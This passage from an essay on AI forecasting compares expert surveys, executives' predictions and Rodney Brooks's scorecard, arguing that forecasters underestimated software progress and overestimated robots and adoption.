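The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that it arrives this century. They give a 20% chance that it won't, so their overall chance for 2050 is about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens around 2057 on a straight line between the published points.

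This is hard to reconcile with the survey of AI researchers. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work, and a system can meet it while losing to the best tenth of professionals, failing at a tenth of the tasks and costing more than the people it replaces. Yet LEAP's experts expect this much easier milestone about 15 years later than AI researchers expect machines to do everything. LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers, who may be more cautious, and its date also has to allow time for the panel to agree, but neither reason seems enough to explain the whole difference.

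Asking people to predict what a panel will believe also creates problems. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discuss an error in how the institute first presented answers to such a question. The institute revised its report, and a critic writing as titotal published a full account of the error.

LEAP asked about robotics in a separate round of questions, so its AGI date doesn't depend on whether robots can do physical tasks such as laundry. In 2023, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI in 2039. In 2025, they expected it in 2031, which is closer to the dates that company leaders give.

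### Dates from people who sell the machines

Elon Musk forecasts that AI will be superhuman at all digital work by the end of 2027. He had earlier forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that scores prominent predictions, counts that earlier forecast as a miss. By September 2026 the site had settled five predictions, and the only hit was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The other three misses were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

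In a more detailed review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

Both verdicts can be right, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a miss on the ledger but as a good forecast by Todd's rule. The ledger is also drawn from the most prominent predictions, and a bold claim with a near deadline is more likely to fail than the average prediction.

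The leaders have obvious reasons to name early dates, since a robot maker who wants investors' money gains by telling them that the hard part is nearly over. Modar Alaoui, the venture capitalist who founded the Humanoids Summit, recalled that investors used to find robots too complicated, too expensive to build and "boring, honestly" (O'Brien, 2025). The AI boom changed their minds, and more than 2,000 people attended the summit in California in December 2025. Experts at Davos made a similar claim in World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026), although they accepted that robots need further advances before they can work in homes.

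A financial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong. If it were the main influence on what leaders predict, their software forecasts should have been far too early, and Todd found that they weren't. Their forecasts about robots have been tested much less.

### Too slow about software

The forecasters' largest misses were in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, and the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2030. AI solved the one about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

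Forecasters have missed repeatedly and in the same direction, which is evidence that their forecasts are unreliable. A single event couldn't show that a 20% forecast was wrong, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
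| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in hours of human work | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
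| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the first two rows were far too low, even though he was more optimistic than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, while AI experts did somewhat better. These misses aren't independent, because a single burst of AI progress could have caused all of them. They show that forecasters were wrong about the last 18 months, but they are weaker evidence that forecasters always underestimate AI progress.

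Todd blames part of the error on the way people read test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and if scores keep doubling, the next three will be 8%, 16% and 32%. A forecaster who sees only a gain of two percentage points will expect 6%, 8% and 10%.

Forecasters who relied on trends in computing power made a related error. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a forecast based on how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI and how fast available computation was growing. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and getting nearly every disputed assumption right. But the forecast centred on the 2050s, which now looks about 20 years too late.

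With this method, a moderate error in the growth rate can move the forecast by more than a decade, even if the premises are sound and the target is exactly right. The leading AI of 2020 took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose a human-level one needs the equivalent of 10³³, or 10 billion times as many. If the effective supply of computation (counting better algorithms as well as more chips) grows tenfold every 3.3 years, the date is 2053. If it grows tenfold every two years, the date is 2040, 13 years earlier.

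### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, who doubts that humanoids will learn dexterity from video, has kept a public record of his forecasts since January 1, 2018. Most have the form "no earlier than" a certain year. In 2026 he scored the last ones due before 2030, including some whose dates had not yet arrived.

He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. He now counts this as correct because nobody has solidly demonstrated a robot doing even one of them. He also counts his forecast that no robot would carry a parcel from a van to inside someone's front door before 2028 as correct. He had expected driverless taxis to reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities no earlier than 2028. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to double that number in 2026, so he expects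 this forecast to hold too.

Brooks's record is impressive, but many of his predictions were easy to get right. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2029, in 2090 or never, so a forecaster who expected nothing to happen would score very well on such predictions. His predictions that something would happen by a certain date are a better test, and those have sometimes been too optimistic. He predicted that some city would ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and he now says that this is in "grave danger". He also judges his own results, and he gives himself credit when a product arrives in a weaker form than its makers promised. For example, he doesn't regard Waymo's taxis as truly driverless, because they need remote helpers, and gig workers to shut doors that passengers leave open.

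His list also included AI software, where his expectations look worse. He predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Such stories may have appeared, but deep learning went on to produce chatbots and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He was cautious about both robots and neural networks, and his caution proved justified only for robots.

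In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, explained why he thinks people predict technology badly. In his view they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

- Research takes 10 to 20 years to turn a new idea into a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Simple models of neurons date from 1943, but neural networks took over image labelling only in 2012.
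- Hype can go from nothing to the sides of a city's buses in about a year, as it did for AI agents in San Francisco.
- Deployment at scale takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. Brooks first sat through a talk about a car that drove itself on a German motorway in 1987.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of continuous use at scale, as it did for electricity in homes and for shipping containers.

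The third figure already fits AI poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic reached a revenue rate of $100 billion less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. Revenue isn't the same as full adoption, and many customers may still be experimenting. But few people who expected adoption to take 20 years would have predicted so much spending so soon.

### Why the errors point in opposite directions

So far, forecasters have mostly underestimated software and overestimated robots. Moravec's robots are decades behind his schedule, while mathematical results arrived decades earlier than the researchers' survey predicted. Both errors can come from the same method. Moravec and Cotra each estimated how long it would take for enough computing power to become available for a task. In mathematics and conversation, more computation did bring more ability, and the supply grew faster than expected. In housework, the computing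 power Moravec thought necessary arrived, but robots still couldn't do the work because they also needed experience and better hands. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) likewise links the speed of future advances to high-quality training data and better understanding of the physical world.

But the two records also measure different things. Software forecasts are mostly about what a program can do on a test, while robot forecasts are mostly about products that work in strangers' homes. The result is less clear when ability and use are considered separately.

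| | What machines can do | What machines have replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Forecasts too late: FrontierMath, Millennium Prize problems | Forecasts too early: radiologists, AI agents in the 2025 workforce |
| Robots | Mixed: general household robots forecast too early, some single chores too late | Forecasts too early: driverless taxis, humanoid workers |

The errors in the right-hand column all run in one direction. Radiology is the clearest case. About a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval in the United States, but Hinton explains that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, while those who predicted a transformed world are still waiting for it. Todd correctly expected no large effect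 on employment or total output by now.

The lower left cell matters most for robots surpassing people, and it may be changing. Robots finished most of Benjie Holson's household challenge sooner than he expected, and sprinting robots overtook the fastest people within a few years. In these tasks, engineers could easily collect practice data or measure success. A forecaster who now corrects for the history of broken promises about robots could predict too late a date for the next such task.

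Even AI researchers have erred in both directions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues repeated 18 questions from their 2016 survey, and the predicted dates for 15 of the tasks had moved later. The predicted dates for automating the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople had also moved later, while the date for AI researchers had moved earlier. The 2023 respondents ranked proving publishable theorems and solving a Millennium Prize problem among the most distant tasks, alongside wiring a house. Machines have done the first two, but no robot has yet worked as an electrician.

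### Can a survey test a claim without a date?

The claim that robots will eventually surpass people at everything has no deadline, so no year can refute it. Surveys can still measure how many informed people believe it, but only if respondents can say no, and the 2023 survey didn't really let them. The team fitted each person's answers to a gamma distribution, a curve whose total probability always reaches 100%. A researcher who thought there was a 30% chance that machines would never do everything had no way to say so, and the fitted curve would treat that doubt as a very long wait. The 50% dates are usable, but the survey can't show that researchers are certain it will happen.

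LEAP handles this better by asking first whether and then when. The median expert gives a 20% chance of no AGI by 2100, which includes both "later" and "never", and that milestone requires no physical work. Experts would presumably be more doubtful about robots that can do everything.

Grace and colleagues asked how soon after high-level machine intelligence AI would be vastly better than people in all professions. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 60% chance within 30 years. Multiplying the 60% by the 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 gives roughly a 30% chance of vastly superhuman machines by 2077, plus a little more because high-level machine intelligence could arrive after 2047 and still be vastly surpassed by 2077. Most respondents therefore expected progress to continue past the human level, though not explosively,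 but nobody asked them whether it would ever stop.

Missed deadlines count against a prediction even if it has no date, especially if its supporters were confident it would have happened by now. Suppose that in 1990 someone was 90% sure that machines would eventually do everything better than people, and thought there was a 45% chance of it by 2026. It hasn't happened, which leaves 45% for a later date and 10% for never, so the person should now be about 82% sure (45 out of 55). If they had put 81% on it happening by 2026, only 9% would be left for a later date, and they should now be about 47% sure (9 out of 19).

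Mowshowitz made a similar point in *AI #194* in November 2026. Several forecasters had shortened their timelines after a METR report on how fast AI is speeding up its own research, and Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now treats an intelligence explosion in 2027 as the baseline. Mowshowitz expects critics to call these forecasters discredited if 2027 passes without one, and argues that they should lose some credibility but not all of it. How much depends on the probability each of them gave, so it makes sense to ask anyone who names a year for a percentage too.
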